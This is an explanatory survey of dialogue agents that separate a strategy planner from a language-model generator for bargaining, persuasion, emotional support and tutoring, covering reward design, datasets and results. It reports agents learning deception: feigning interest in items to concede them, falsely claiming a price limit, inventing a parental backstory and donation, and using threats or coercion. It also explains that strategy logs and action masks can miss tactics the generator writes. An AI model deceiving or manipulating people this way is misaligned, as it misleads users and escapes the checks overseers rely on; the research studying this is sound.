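# Separating Strategy Planning from Utterance Generation in Goal-Oriented Dialogue

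## How a dialogue agent is divided into a planner and a generator

A goal-oriented dialogue agent is a computer program that holds a conversation to bring about a particular result, such as a lower price, a donation to charity, a calmer user, or a student who can translate a phrase. Many recent agents have two parts. The planner chooses the type of move to make next, such as proposing a price or appealing to emotion. The generator, usually a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text), writes the sentence that the user reads. Researchers introduced the division to control an agent's tactics without making its language worse. As a side effect, the choice of tactic exists as a separate label before the user sees any text, which matters to anyone worried about manipulation by AI systems.

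### Conversations in which the agent has its own aim

The most familiar dialogue systems work on the user's behalf. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the classic design, in which a program helps someone with a specific task, such as making a travel reservation, by filling in a set of slots. The program's goal is the same as the user's, and it mostly has to find out what that goal is.

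In bargaining, by contrast, the two sides' interests conflict. When an agent buys a used television, the seller loses every dollar the agent saves, and so has reason to resist. *DialoGraph* (Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) classes negotiation and persuasion as non-collaborative tasks, where the other person's intentions are hidden and the best strategy is far from obvious. Negotiation still has to end in terms that both sides accept. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) defines persuasion as an attempt to change one particular person's attitude or behaviour. In that study, one online worker tried to persuade another to give part of the payment for the task to the charity Save the Children.

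In emotional support and tutoring, the agent's and user's goals seem more closely aligned, since a distressed person wants to feel better and a student presumably wants to learn, but the two can still disagree about the means. For example, in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instructed their tutoring agent not to tell the student the answer, though students often want to be told.

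The agent in *DiPS* (2026) tries to persuade residents to leave during a fire evacuation, and picks a persuasion strategy at each turn. In simulated evacuations, a language model without this selection step succeeded 88% of the time. When the researchers gave the agent strategies that did not suit the resident, it succeeded 51% of the time, so a bad choice of strategy can evidently be worse than no explicit choice.

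### Acts, strategies and one turn of a sale

A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does, such as greeting someone, asking a question or proposing a price. A strategy is a label for how an utterance advances the speaker's goal, for instance by building rapport. One message can carry both. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a buyer who says good morning, mentions that a brother wrecked the old kit, and asks for a new pair for $10. The dialogue act is an introduction, and the strategies include proposing a price, being informal, and talking about family to build rapport. They use 10 dialogue acts and 21 strategies for the same collection of bargaining conversations. Many other papers treat the two terms as synonyms.

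The planner, also called the dialogue policy or dialogue manager, picks the next act or strategy from a fixed list called the action set. It can be a small neural network, a search procedure, or a language model prompted to output only a label. The generator turns that label into a message. In many recent systems the generator is a frozen model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same while researchers train or run the planner. Deng and colleagues, who train a small planner beside a frozen model, point out that commercial language models are closed to outsiders and that retraining a large model for every application is expensive.

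He, Chen and colleagues built an early negotiation agent with this design. Their paper, *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), illustrates how the parts work with the sale of a used television. The television is about ten years old, has a new lamp, and is listed at $275. The buyer has a private target of $192. After greetings, the buyer asks about the television's condition, and the seller vouches for it. The buyer then objects that $275 is high for a television of that age and suggests $150.

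It is now the seller's turn, and the history up to this point reduces to five labels: greet, greet, inquire, inform, propose(150). A planner in the seller's place could agree, ask something, or name another price. Suppose it chooses counter(245). The generator receives that label together with the conversation, and has to produce a sentence. The real seller called $150 a little too low and offered $245 with free delivery for a buyer who lived nearby. A generator could as well write: "I only just replaced the lamp, so I'd need $245 for it." Both messages carry out the same act, though one adds a concession and the other a reason. (The real pair settled on $225, delivery included.)

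Both parties to that sale were people, and software labeled their sentences afterwards. An agent instead starts with a label and generates a sentence from it. Action sets differ in how much the label specifies. In He and colleagues' scheme, the label includes the price. The closest label in Deng and colleagues' work is "Propose a counter price". The language model receives this as an instruction to propose a new price or price range, so the model chooses the number.

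### The decision process

Planner research borrows its mathematics from the Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made one after another under uncertainty. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, compared four recent planners, and all four rest on it. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, write the process as ⟨S, A, R, P, γ⟩:

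- S is the set of states. The state s_t is the conversation up to turn t.
- A is the action set, and a_t is the act that the planner chooses at turn t.
- R is the reward, a number r(s_t, a_t) that measures progress towards the goal.
- P is the transition function, which gives the chance of each possible next state after an act.
- γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

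A policy π gives the probability of each act in each state. The planner's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

π* = arg max_π E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γᵀ r(s_T, a_T) ]

Here T is the last turn and E is the average over all the ways the conversation might go. The average is needed because nobody can predict the other person's reply.

For bargaining, Deng and colleagues base the reward on the sale-to-list ratio. When the agent is the buyer, this is the deal price minus the seller's target, divided by the buyer's target minus the seller's target. If the agent had bought the television for $225, the ratio would be (225 − 275) / (192 − 275), or about 0.60. At $245 it would be about 0.36. The formula uses only prices, so a discount gets the same score whether the agent won it with a lie or a good argument.

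The generator, a language model, is part of the planner's environment, along with the user. The planner outputs an act label, and the next state includes both the generated sentence and the user's reply. The same act in the same conversation can lead to many different next states, and Yu and colleagues design their search around that randomness.

Developers can also apply reinforcement learning (training by reward) to the language model itself. The action is then the text, and training shifts the generator's weights towards wording that gets results. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) does this, with rewards for both the outcome and changes in the other party's beliefs along the way. The trained persuader won full acceptance from a simulated partner in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for the strongest model that received only a prompt.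 A persuasive agent therefore does not need a separate planner. When the generator is frozen, reward can change only how often the planner picks each of its labels, whereas training the generator can produce new tactics anywhere in the wording, including ones that match no label. A frozen generator still keeps any persuasive habits it already had, and the planner may have no labels for those either.

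### Four collections of conversations

Most planner studies draw on the same few datasets. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (2025) uses all four of these:

| Dataset | What the people do | Size | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CraigslistBargain | A buyer and a seller haggle over an item from a real online listing | 6,682 dialogues | 11 in the planner studies |
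| ESConv | A trained supporter comforts someone in distress | 1,300 dialogues | 8 |
| CIMA | A tutor helps a student put an English phrase into Italian | 5,850 tutor replies | 5 |
| PersuasionForGood | One person asks another to donate to Save the Children | 1,017 dialogues, 300 of them labelled | 10 persuasion strategies and 7 other acts |

The 11 bargaining labels come from a set of 15 in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling* (2020), minus four that only end the conversation. Planner papers call them strategies, but most are acts in the narrow sense, such as greeting, asking, confirming and disagreeing, and none describes how a speaker justifies a price. The people in the dataset justified prices in many ways. He and colleagues quote a buyer who pleads that the item is for a very sick mother. A planner limited to these 11 labels has none for such a plea, so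 a record of its choices could not show one.

ESConv's labels, such as reflecting feelings, self-disclosure, reassurance and suggestions, are closer to real strategies. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) had each supporter select a strategy and then write a message to fit it, so one person did the planner's job and then the generator's. Planners usually choose one label per turn, but *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports two or more strategies in 17.7% of the supporters' messages.

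In *CIMA* (Stasaski, Kao and Hearst, 2020), a tutor can give a hint, ask an open question, correct, confirm, or do something else. *CIMA* collected replies from three tutors to each student turn because a tutor usually has more than one valid response. A planner that chooses differently from a human tutor is therefore not necessarily wrong.

PersuasionForGood has the labels most relevant to manipulation, including logical appeal, credibility appeal and "foot-in-the-door", which means making a small request first and a larger one later. Yu and colleagues let their planner use only seven of the 17 labels. They left out some because a chatbot could not use them honestly, since it has no donation of its own to cite as an example and no personal story to tell. They kept emotion appeal, which Wang and colleagues define to cover storytelling, empathy, anger and guilt. The language model is instructed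 to use an emotion appeal, but not which emotion to appeal to.

### What counts as manipulation

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives guilt-tripping someone into a charitable donation as an example of manipulation, because it works on the target's emotions and bypasses rational deliberation. But an emotional subject alone does not make an appeal manipulative. A true statement about children in a war zone may upset the listener and still be a good reason to donate.

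El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by the means of influence. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, build on this account and treat deception as a special case of manipulation, but keep coercion separate because it forcibly narrows a person's options. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) includes pressure and coercion in its broader list of unethical persuasion techniques, along with false scarcity, deceptive information and the exploitation of vulnerable people.

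*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* points out that peer pressure does not seem to bypass reason, so a definition of manipulation based only on bypassing reason would miss it. A workable definition for dialogue agents is therefore influence that works by deception, pressure or exploiting a weakness, and not by reasons the person can weigh. In the television sale, the label counter(245) fits both a seller who manipulates by inventing a rival buyer to hurry the deal and a seller who points to the new lamp, which is not manipulation.

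The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that their own distinction is hard to maintain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites solid health evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Even a perfect record of the tactics an agent tried would therefore be only weak evidence of what it achieved.

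### Inspection and restriction

Planners can learn bad tactics. When Huang and colleagues added inappropriate strategies to the options planners could choose from, the planners increasingly used threats in negotiation, and deception and coercion in persuasion, as training went on. A separate strategy layer offers two possible defences, but how well either works is an open question.

The natural way for an outsider to inspect such a planner is to read the strategy log, which records the acts the planner chose at each turn. The log is informative only if its labels distinguish honest tactics from manipulative ones and the generator's text carries out the act that the label specifies.

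A developer can easily restrict the planner by deleting an act from the action set or by adding an action mask, a rule that sets the probability of a forbidden act to zero before the planner chooses. Either measure guarantees that the planner will never select the act, but doesn't by itself stop the language model from writing a sentence that performs that act when the planner has selected a permitted one.

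## Why planning was first separated from wording

Dialogue systems had a separate part for making decisions long before large language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) traces systems that treat a conversation as a Markov decision process back to 1997. Lewis's talk slides, *Deal of No Deal?*, illustrate the older design with a program that books restaurants. One part turns the customer's sentence into a record with slots for food, price and location. A second part finds the price slot empty and picks the act query(price), and a third part words the question. Researchers could train the second part by reinforcement learning, but they had to design new slots for each task and have people label conversations with them.

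By 2017 many researchers preferred end-to-end models, in which one neural network reads the conversation and writes the reply word by word. Such a network learns from unlabeled transcripts. In 2018, He et al. returned to separate components for planning and wording because developers could not control the strategy of end-to-end negotiators, and reinforcement learning tended to ruin their language.

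### How reward damaged the language

The best-known end-to-end negotiator came from Facebook. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations for *Deal or No Deal?* in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. A network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. It averaged 4.7 points against human partners, who averaged 5.8.

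The researchers then let the network practise against another model and rewarded it for its score. Each word x_t that the agent wrote received the credit

γ^(T−t) (r − μ)

where r is the agent's final score, μ is the running average of earlier scores, T is the length of the conversation and γ is 0.95, so later words count for more. Training makes words with positive credit more likely and words with negative credit less likely. After an unusually good deal, every word the agent used becomes more likely, including words that had nothing to do with the result. The credit depends only on points, so bad grammar costs nothing as long as the other model still agrees.

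When both models learned at once, they drifted away from English. Lewis reproduces a conversation in which one agent writes "balls have zero to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me". (Newspapers mistook such exchanges for a newly invented language, an error that The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) corrected.) To fix the drift, Lewis and colleagues froze the partner model. After every four reinforcement updates, they also made one update on human conversations, which pulled the wording back towards English.

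With these repairs the agent stayed fluent and beat the frozen imitator by 7.1 points to 4.2. But it scored lower than people when negotiating with them, 4.3 to 5.0, and the share of conversations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. The reward-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn, and many people left with nothing rather than give in.

Although nobody had programmed them to, some of the agents also pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could "concede" it later. Lewis and colleagues point out that the people in their data were mostly honest, so a model that imitated them would rarely write a deceptive message, but an agent that maximises reward is not constrained in this way. The tactic was spread through the same weights that produced the grammar, so developers had no separate component where they could find it or switch it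 off.

He et al. encountered a less dramatic version of the control problem. Their word-level imitation model, playing the buyer of a fitness tracker listed at $60, offered $52 and then accepted $60 in its next message. A developer who wanted a tougher buyer could only adjust the training data or the reward. He et al. also cite Li et al. for repetitive language under reinforcement learning. This isn't quite fair, because Li et al. attribute the repetitive loops to imitation training, and their reinforcement learning made conversations last longer before a loop began.

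### Parser, manager and generator

The agent that He and colleagues built has a parser, a manager and a generator. The parser turns each message into a "coarse dialogue act", which consists of an intent and, if there is one, a price. It checks simple rules in order, and the first match decides the intent. It labels the first price in a conversation as *propose*, a new price as *counter*, a repeated price as *insist*, and a phrase such as "too high" with no number as *vague-price*. It can label a message that follows a question as *inform* regardless of its content. If no rule matches, it outputs *unknown*.

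In the television sale, the label propose(150) leaves out the buyer's argument about the set's age. He et al. intended this, because the acts only have to record the rough course of the bargaining. Rules assign the labels, so thousands of human conversations could also be labelled without annotators, which removed much of the cost of the older designs.

The manager is the planner. It is a recurrent neural network that gives the probability

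p_θ(z_t | z_<t, c)

where z_t is the next act, z_<t is the sequence of earlier acts, c is the scenario (such as the item's description) and θ stands for the network's weights. The manager receives no messages, only acts. Prices reach it on a common scale, with 1 for the agent's target and 0 for its bottom line. A seller's target is the listing price and its bottom line is 70% of that, so $245 for the $275 television becomes (245 − 192.50) / (275 − 192.50), or about 0.64. The same 0.64 stands for an equally firm counter-offer on a bicycle or an apartment.

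The generator takes its wording from a database of human messages in which a placeholder replaces each price, as in "How about [price]?" Each message is stored with the one before it and the acts of both. If the manager answers a propose act with counter(245), the generator finds messages that countered a proposal and ranks them by how closely the preceding message resembles the current one. It then draws one of the top matches, favouring common word sequences, and fills in $245.

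Every sentence therefore starts from human English, but it also includes anything its writer expressed beyond the chosen intent. In one transcript the agent, again buying a fitness tracker, tells the seller "yes, i really need one". None of the intents represents a claim of need, so the manager cannot have chosen to make it.

### Three rewards for the same agent

The manager first learns to imitate the sequences of acts in human conversations. He and colleagues then train it further by reinforcement learning, with the update

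θ ← θ + η Σ_i ∇_θ log p_θ(a_i | a_<i, c) (r − b)

Here a_i is the i-th piece of an act that the manager produced (an intent or a price), η is the learning rate, r is the reward and b is the average reward so far. (The paper has a minus sign after the first θ, which would make rewarded acts less likely.) The principle is the same as in Facebook's training, except that the update assigns credit to pieces of acts instead of English words. It doesn't change the generator.

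They tried three rewards:

- **Utility** rises in a straight line with the price. It is 1 for the buyer at the buyer's target, 1 for the seller at the listing price, and 0 for both halfway between. For the television, halfway is $233.50. The $225 deal would give the buyer about 0.20 and the seller about −0.20.
- **Fairness** penalises the gap between the two utilities. It is 0 when they are equal, and about −0.41 for the $225 deal.
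- **Length** is the number of messages, so the agent gains by keeping the conversation going.

Each reward function gives −1 for a conversation that ends without a deal. The manager was trained over 5,000 conversations against a frozen model that imitated people. A developer could thus make the negotiator selfish, fair-minded or talkative by changing the reward, without changing the parser or generator.

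### Results with human partners

He and colleagues put their agents online and had paid workers bargain with them. Each worker got either an agent or another worker as a partner, and afterwards rated from 1 to 5 whether the partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. The word-level agents are end-to-end networks with the same kinds of training. These are the results on CraigslistBargain:

| Partner | Human-likeness | Utility | Chats ending in a deal | Messages per chat |
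| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | 10.2 |
| Word-level, imitation only | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | 7.8 |
| Act-level, imitation only | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | 14.0 |
| Word-level, utility reward | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | 2.5 |
| Act-level, utility reward | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | 6.7 |
| Word-level, fairness reward | 1.8 | −0.62 | 75% | 9.4 |
| Act-level, fairness reward | 3.0 | −0.28 | 68% | 7.1 |
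| Word-level, length reward | 1.9 | −0.79 | 85% | 13.8 |
| Act-level, length reward | 3.0 | 0.89 | 40% | 11.8 |
| Act-level, price set by a rule | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | 11.4 |

When trained only by imitation, the two designs seemed about equally human, and their scores of 3.0 and 3.3 did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning made both less human-like, but the effect was far larger for the word-level agent than for the act-level agents. The word-level agent's three most common sentences made up 81.6% of its output under the utility reward and 100% under each of the other two rewards. Under the utility reward, it almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price.

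The agents in this comparison also differ in how they produce sentences, though. The word-level agents compose theirs, while the act-level agents retrieve human sentences and so can hardly become ungrammatical, whatever their reward. He and colleagues also left out Facebook's repair, the regular updates on human conversations, when they trained word-level agents on the book-and-hat game, and they describe no such updates for CraigslistBargain. Some of the gap in the table may come from these choices rather than from the separation.

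Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, provide a better test of that point, because their generator is a neural network that composes its own text. They attribute the damage to using the same parameters to decide what to say and how to say it. They had the agent first pick one of 50 learned codes and then write a message from it. The codes group messages by their effect on the rest of the conversation, so two differently worded offers of the same split can share a code. Reinforcement learning then changed only the part that picks the code. This agent repeated a message in 1% of conversations, compared with 12% for a word-level agent that did have the updates on human text. The benefit was slight in chats with people, who rated the language of the code-based approach 3.60 out of 5 and that of the word-level approach 3.52.

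However, the 50 codes are learned, so nobody chose their meanings. He et al. object that researchers can interpret such codes afterwards but cannot use them to control the strategy. Separation alone seems enough to protect the quality of the language, but anyone who wants to inspect or restrict tactics also needs named labels for them.

### What separation did not cure

The act-level agent with the utility reward got its full target price whenever it made a deal, but it made one in only 22% of chats, fewer than its word-level counterpart. It had learned to name a price and refuse to change it. The model it trained against often accepted the price after a few rounds, whereas people got annoyed. This mismatch matters just as much for later planners that learn from simulated users.

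The −1 for a failed negotiation was too weak to deter the agent from insisting on its target. An agent that insists earns 1 if the other side gives in, which happens with probability p, and −1 otherwise, so its average reward is 2p − 1. Against a partner that nearly always yields, this is close to 1, and no compromise earns a higher reward. With people, p was 22%, so the average was −0.56. (The utilities in the table must be averages over completed deals, since 1.00 would otherwise be impossible.) The same arithmetic gives about −0.11 for the act-level agent that had only imitated people. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered the agent's average reward with people, even though it was trained on that reward.

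The other two rewards, fairness and length, worked no better. He et al. conclude that the act-level agents optimised their rewards, but in chats with people the fairness agent scored lower on fairness than the imitator (−0.56 against −0.12). The length agent averaged fewer messages than the imitator (11.8 against 14.0). It did learn ways to prolong a chat, such as asking more questions. When it played the buyer, 42.4% of its messages were questions, compared with 30.2% for the other agents.

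The agent also learned to be stubborn. In one transcript it asks for the fitness tracker at $36 three times, with different wording each time, then enters $36 as its formal offer even though the seller has said the price will not go below $50. Each sentence is fluent, but the repetition that had spoiled the word-level agents' language now appears in the choice of dialogue acts, which a better generator could not fix.

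### A written rule for the price

He and colleagues got their best results from a hybrid system in which a simple statistical model learned from human conversations picks the next intent and a rule written by the developers sets the price. When the agent makes a counter-offer, it proposes the midpoint between the two current offers. A selling agent accepts any offer at or above its bottom line (for a buyer, at or below) and rejects the rest.

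For the television, with the seller at $275 and the buyer at $150, the hybrid would counter at $212.50, whereas the human seller held out for $245. People rated the hybrid 3.6 for human-likeness, the highest of any agent. Its utility was 0.23, and it reached a deal in 75% of chats. These results give it a score of about −0.08 on the training reward, better than the agents trained by reinforcement learning and slightly better than the human workers' −0.15. The hybrid's rule always gives some ground, so it avoided the stubbornness that the reinforcement learning agents had learned over 5,000 practice conversations.

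The rule is easy to read and change, but also easy to exploit. If a buyer opened at $100, the seller would counter with $187.50, below its own bottom line of $192.50, and nothing in the published rule prevents this. Like an action mask, the rule leaves the wording to the generator.

Later systems kept the arrangement but replaced the retrieved sentences with a language model. *FishBargain* (2025), an agent for sellers on the online flea market Xianyu, uses a planner to pick the action, a sampler to draw a price at random between a lower and an upper bound, and a language model to write the message. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating models, builds its simulated opponent similarly. It fixes the opponent's act and price, then passes them to a language model with instructions to repeat the exact price and introduce no new information. The second instruction is meant to prevent unplanned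 claims like the one the fitness-tracker buyer made, though a language model may not obey it.

### Reward applied to whole messages since then

Word-level reinforcement learning no longer has to ruin an agent's language. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four language models as sellers with no act layer and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Most of them improved and kept writing usable English. On a scale where failure scores −0.3 and the best possible deal scores 1, a 12-billion-parameter seller went from 0.525 to 0.601. Training the smallest model at ten times the study's standard learning rate still degraded its language. It began 53.4% of its messages with "I appreciate", and 91.6% contained fragments of the code that was supposed to carry its offer separately. In negotiations that failed, it kept making counteroffers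 without conceding anything.

Fluency is therefore a weaker reason to separate planning from wording than it was in 2018, but the control problem remains. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer on complete messages. Early in training it made such low offers that sellers kept walking away. Later it learned to concede, and on a held-out set of products it reached a deal in 92% of the negotiations where a deal could benefit both sides. In one of these negotiations, it opened at $10 and closed at $30 after telling the seller "I can go no higher," which was false because its budget was $56. The model also had to state each offer in a separate tag, but the tag holds only the type of move and the price, so it would have been identical if $30 had really been the model's limit.

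## Training a small planner by reinforcement learning

Researchers who leave the language model's weights unchanged have to use the reward to train something else. In PPDPP (plug-and-play dialogue policy planner), Deng and colleagues use it to train a small planner, while a frozen GPT-3.5 writes all of the system's messages. Other copies of GPT-3.5 play the user and score the conversations, so the planner can practise without people after a first stage of training on human conversations. Many later planners build on this design or use it as a baseline.

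### Copying human choices

The planner is RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that suits classifying text better than writing it. It reads the conversation so far and gives a probability to each act in the action set. Training starts with human conversations whose turns already have labels, and minimises the loss

L = −(1/|D|) Σ_d (1/T_d) Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | s_t)

D is the set of conversations, T_d is the number of turns in conversation d, s_t is the conversation up to turn t, y_t is the act the person chose at that turn, and θ is the planner's weights. A turn adds 0.69 to the sum if the planner gave the person's act a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if it gave 0.9. The planner therefore learns to imitate the acts people chose, including those that didn't work.

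### A practice conversation

For the second stage, Deng and colleagues keep only the background of each case, such as a patient's problem or an item's description and target prices. One turn of emotional support then goes as follows:

1. The planner picks an act, for example "Reflection of feelings".
2. A lookup table turns the label into a fixed instruction, here that the therapist acknowledges the patient's feelings about the situation.
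3. The frozen model receives its role, the instruction and the conversation, and writes one short sentence.
4. A second copy of the model plays the patient and replies. It knows the patient's emotion and type of problem but does not see the planner's label.
5. A third copy, the reward model, reads the conversation and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the patient's issue has been solved.

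The possible answers are that the patient feels worse (−1), the same (−0.5) or better (0.5), or that the issue is solved (1). Because the reward model's answers vary, the researchers sample ten and average their scores. Six answers of "better" and four of "solved", for instance, would average 0.7. Once the average reaches a threshold, the conversation ends as a success and the average becomes the reward. Until then, the planner gets −0.1 for each turn, up to a limit of eight turns.

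The threshold for emotional support is 0.5, so a conversation can succeed even if nine of the ten answers are only that the patient feels better. Tutoring is stricter because all ten answers must be that the student translated the whole sentence correctly. In bargaining, all ten must be that there is a deal, and the reward is then the sale-to-list ratio. For example, the $225 television deal would earn about 0.60.

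The two targets for the television, $275 and $192, are $83 apart. With a penalty of 0.1 per turn, an extra turn of haggling raises the buyer's reward only if it lowers the price by more than about $8.30.

### From rewards to weights

An act early in the conversation can affect everything after it, so the planner credits each act with the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards from that turn on:

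R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … + γ^(T−t) r_T

Suppose a conversation succeeds on its third turn with rewards of −0.1, −0.1 and 1.0, and γ is 0.9. Working backwards:

- R₃ = 1.00
- R₂ = −0.1 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.80
- R₁ = −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.62

The planner's weights then change by

θ ← θ + α R_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

where α is the learning rate. This is a policy-gradient update. The gradient points towards weights that make the chosen act more likely in that situation, and the return sets how far to move. All three acts in the example become more likely, the last one most of all. If the final reward had been −0.5, the returns would have been about −0.60, −0.55 and −0.50, and all three acts would have become less likely.

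(The paper prints the same mistaken minus sign as He and colleagues' paper. The printed discount also shrinks early rewards instead of late ones. Deng and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so the choice of discount formula makes almost no difference.)

When a conversation ends well, PPDPP, like Facebook's training, also rewards moves that had nothing to do with the result. It doesn't subtract an average reward to correct for easy cases. But across 1,000 practice conversations, useful moves should appear more often in the ones that end well.

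### Results from the GPT-3.5 era

Deng and colleagues ran these tests with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as the agent, the user and the reward model. In plain prompting, the model gets the task description but no act.

| Agent | Emotional support: success | Tutoring: success | Bargaining: deals | Bargaining: buyer's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompting | 76.9% | 69.0% | 38.3% | 0.159 |
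| Planner, human labels only | 73.1% | 79.6% | 66.5% | 0.228 |
| Planner, reinforcement learning only | 83.8% | 82.3% | 62.2% | 0.335 |
| Planner, both stages | 84.6% | 84.1% | 61.2% | 0.338 |

The gain was 10 of 130 test cases in emotional support and 17 of 113 in tutoring. Training the planner to copy people helped in tutoring, where every exercise has the same form, but in emotional support it did worse than using no planner. Reinforcement learning alone achieved nearly the full result, so the human labels contributed little.

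In bargaining, the buyer's share is the average sale-to-list ratio, with failed negotiations counted as 0. Reinforcement learning raised it from 0.228 to 0.338 but lowered the deal rate from 66.5% to 61.2%. Among completed deals, the average share therefore rose from about 0.34 to 0.55. For the television, that would lower the price from about $247 to about $229. The planner learned to bargain harder and lost some deals as a result, as He and colleagues' agent had done on a larger scale. GPT-3.5 played the sellers, so nobody knows how many human sellers would have walked away.

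The frozen model also affects the outcome. When the researchers used Vicuna or LLaMA-2-Chat, two open models from 2023, instead of GPT-3.5 to write the buyer's messages, the buyer's share was higher but fewer negotiations ended in a deal. They suggest that GPT-3.5 compromises more readily when it chooses the price.

All of these scores depend on the simulated users and the reward model. On emotional support, sampling ten answers instead of one raised the reward model's F1 score against human labels from 88.2 to 93.4 out of 100. Sampling more answers also gave the planner a finer-grained reward. With rewards from a single answer, the buyer's share reached only 0.262. Annotators who compared simulated and human replies over whole conversations found the simulated ones more natural in 36% of cases and the human ones in 18%. But a simulated seller whose replies sound natural can still give in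 sooner than a person would.

Three annotators also read 100 conversations to compare PPDPP's replies with those of three methods that steer the model by prompts or written feedback. They preferred PPDPP overall to each of the three methods in both emotional support and bargaining. Against Ask-an-Expert, in which a second language model reasons about the patient's feelings and recommends what to do, PPDPP won 34% of the emotional-support comparisons overall and lost 24%, but on comforting alone it won 14% and lost 27%. This comparison cannot confirm the gains in the table because the annotators did not talk to the agents and plain prompting was not one of the methods compared.

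### Practising with different kinds of people

PPDPP trains against one simulated user. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how it performs with varied users. They wrote 300 personas combining personality traits with decision-making styles, and gave these users ways to resist, such as attacking a charity's credibility, pleading hardship or stalling. In charity persuasion, PPDPP beat plain prompting by 37 percentage points with users who had a "behavioral" decision-making style, but by only 2 points with neurotic users. With "directive" users, it did 2 points worse than plain prompting.

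The TRIP planner changes both the input and the training. Before each choice, a language model writes notes on what the user seems to want, such as a target price, and what the user is likely to do next. The planner (BERT, a model closely related to RoBERTa) takes these notes and the conversation as input. It is trained in conversations with 40 simulated users with different personas. The rewards are close to PPDPP's: 1 for an agreed donation or the sale-to-list ratio for a deal, −1 for failure, and −0.1 per turn.

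| Agent | Deals | Buyer's share | Donations agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompting | 44.4% | 0.222 | 9.3% |
| PPDPP | 58.6% | 0.314 | 32.3% |
| TRIP, trained on one user | 57.7% | 0.351 | 44.0% |
| TRIP, without notes on the user | 69.9% | 0.388 | 51.3% |
| TRIP | 68.9% | 0.410 | 55.3% |

Variety in training mattered more than the notes. It slowed learning over the first 400 practice conversations, but PPDPP learned faster at first and then got worse at bargaining after about 600. The notes raised the buyer's share and slightly reduced the number of deals. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent focusing more on its own benefit.

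The simulated test users were built the same way as TRIP's training users, whereas PPDPP had trained against a user with no persona, so some of TRIP's lead may come from having trained on similar users. Conversations with people are better evidence, though there were few of them. Twenty crowdworkers held a total of 50 conversations with each agent. TRIP did better than both PPDPP and plain prompting. PPDPP closed more deals than plain prompting but needed more turns.

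In one of the simulated conversations, a user objects that they have their own children to support. TRIP picks the strategy "Personal Story", and the frozen language model makes up a story, writing "As a parent myself" and claiming to have given $100. TRIP's instruction would have allowed a true story about a child the charity had helped. Yu and colleagues had excluded strategy labels like "Personal Story".

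### Estimating the value of each act

A policy-gradient planner learns only after a conversation has ended. A value-based planner instead estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that should follow if it chooses act a in situation s, and picks the act with the highest estimate. *DialogXpert* (Bin Abdur Rakib, Mehrish et al., 2025) used this approach to rank suggestions from a frozen language model.

At each turn the language model sees the conversation and the action set and proposes four acts. BERT, with fixed weights, converts the conversation and each proposed act into a list of numbers, and a network of three layers turns that list into a score. Only this small network learns. Its loss is

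L(θ) = E[(Q_θ(s, a) − y)²], with y = r + γ max_a′ Q_θ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the turn, s′ is the next situation and a′ ranges over the acts available there. In the three-turn example, the first turn earned −0.1. If the network already values the best second act at 0.80, the target for the first is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.80, or 0.62. This equals the return from before, but the network can calculate it as soon as the second turn begins, and it can learn from the same stored turn many times. The drawback is that the target contains the network's own estimate, so an error in one estimate can spread to others.

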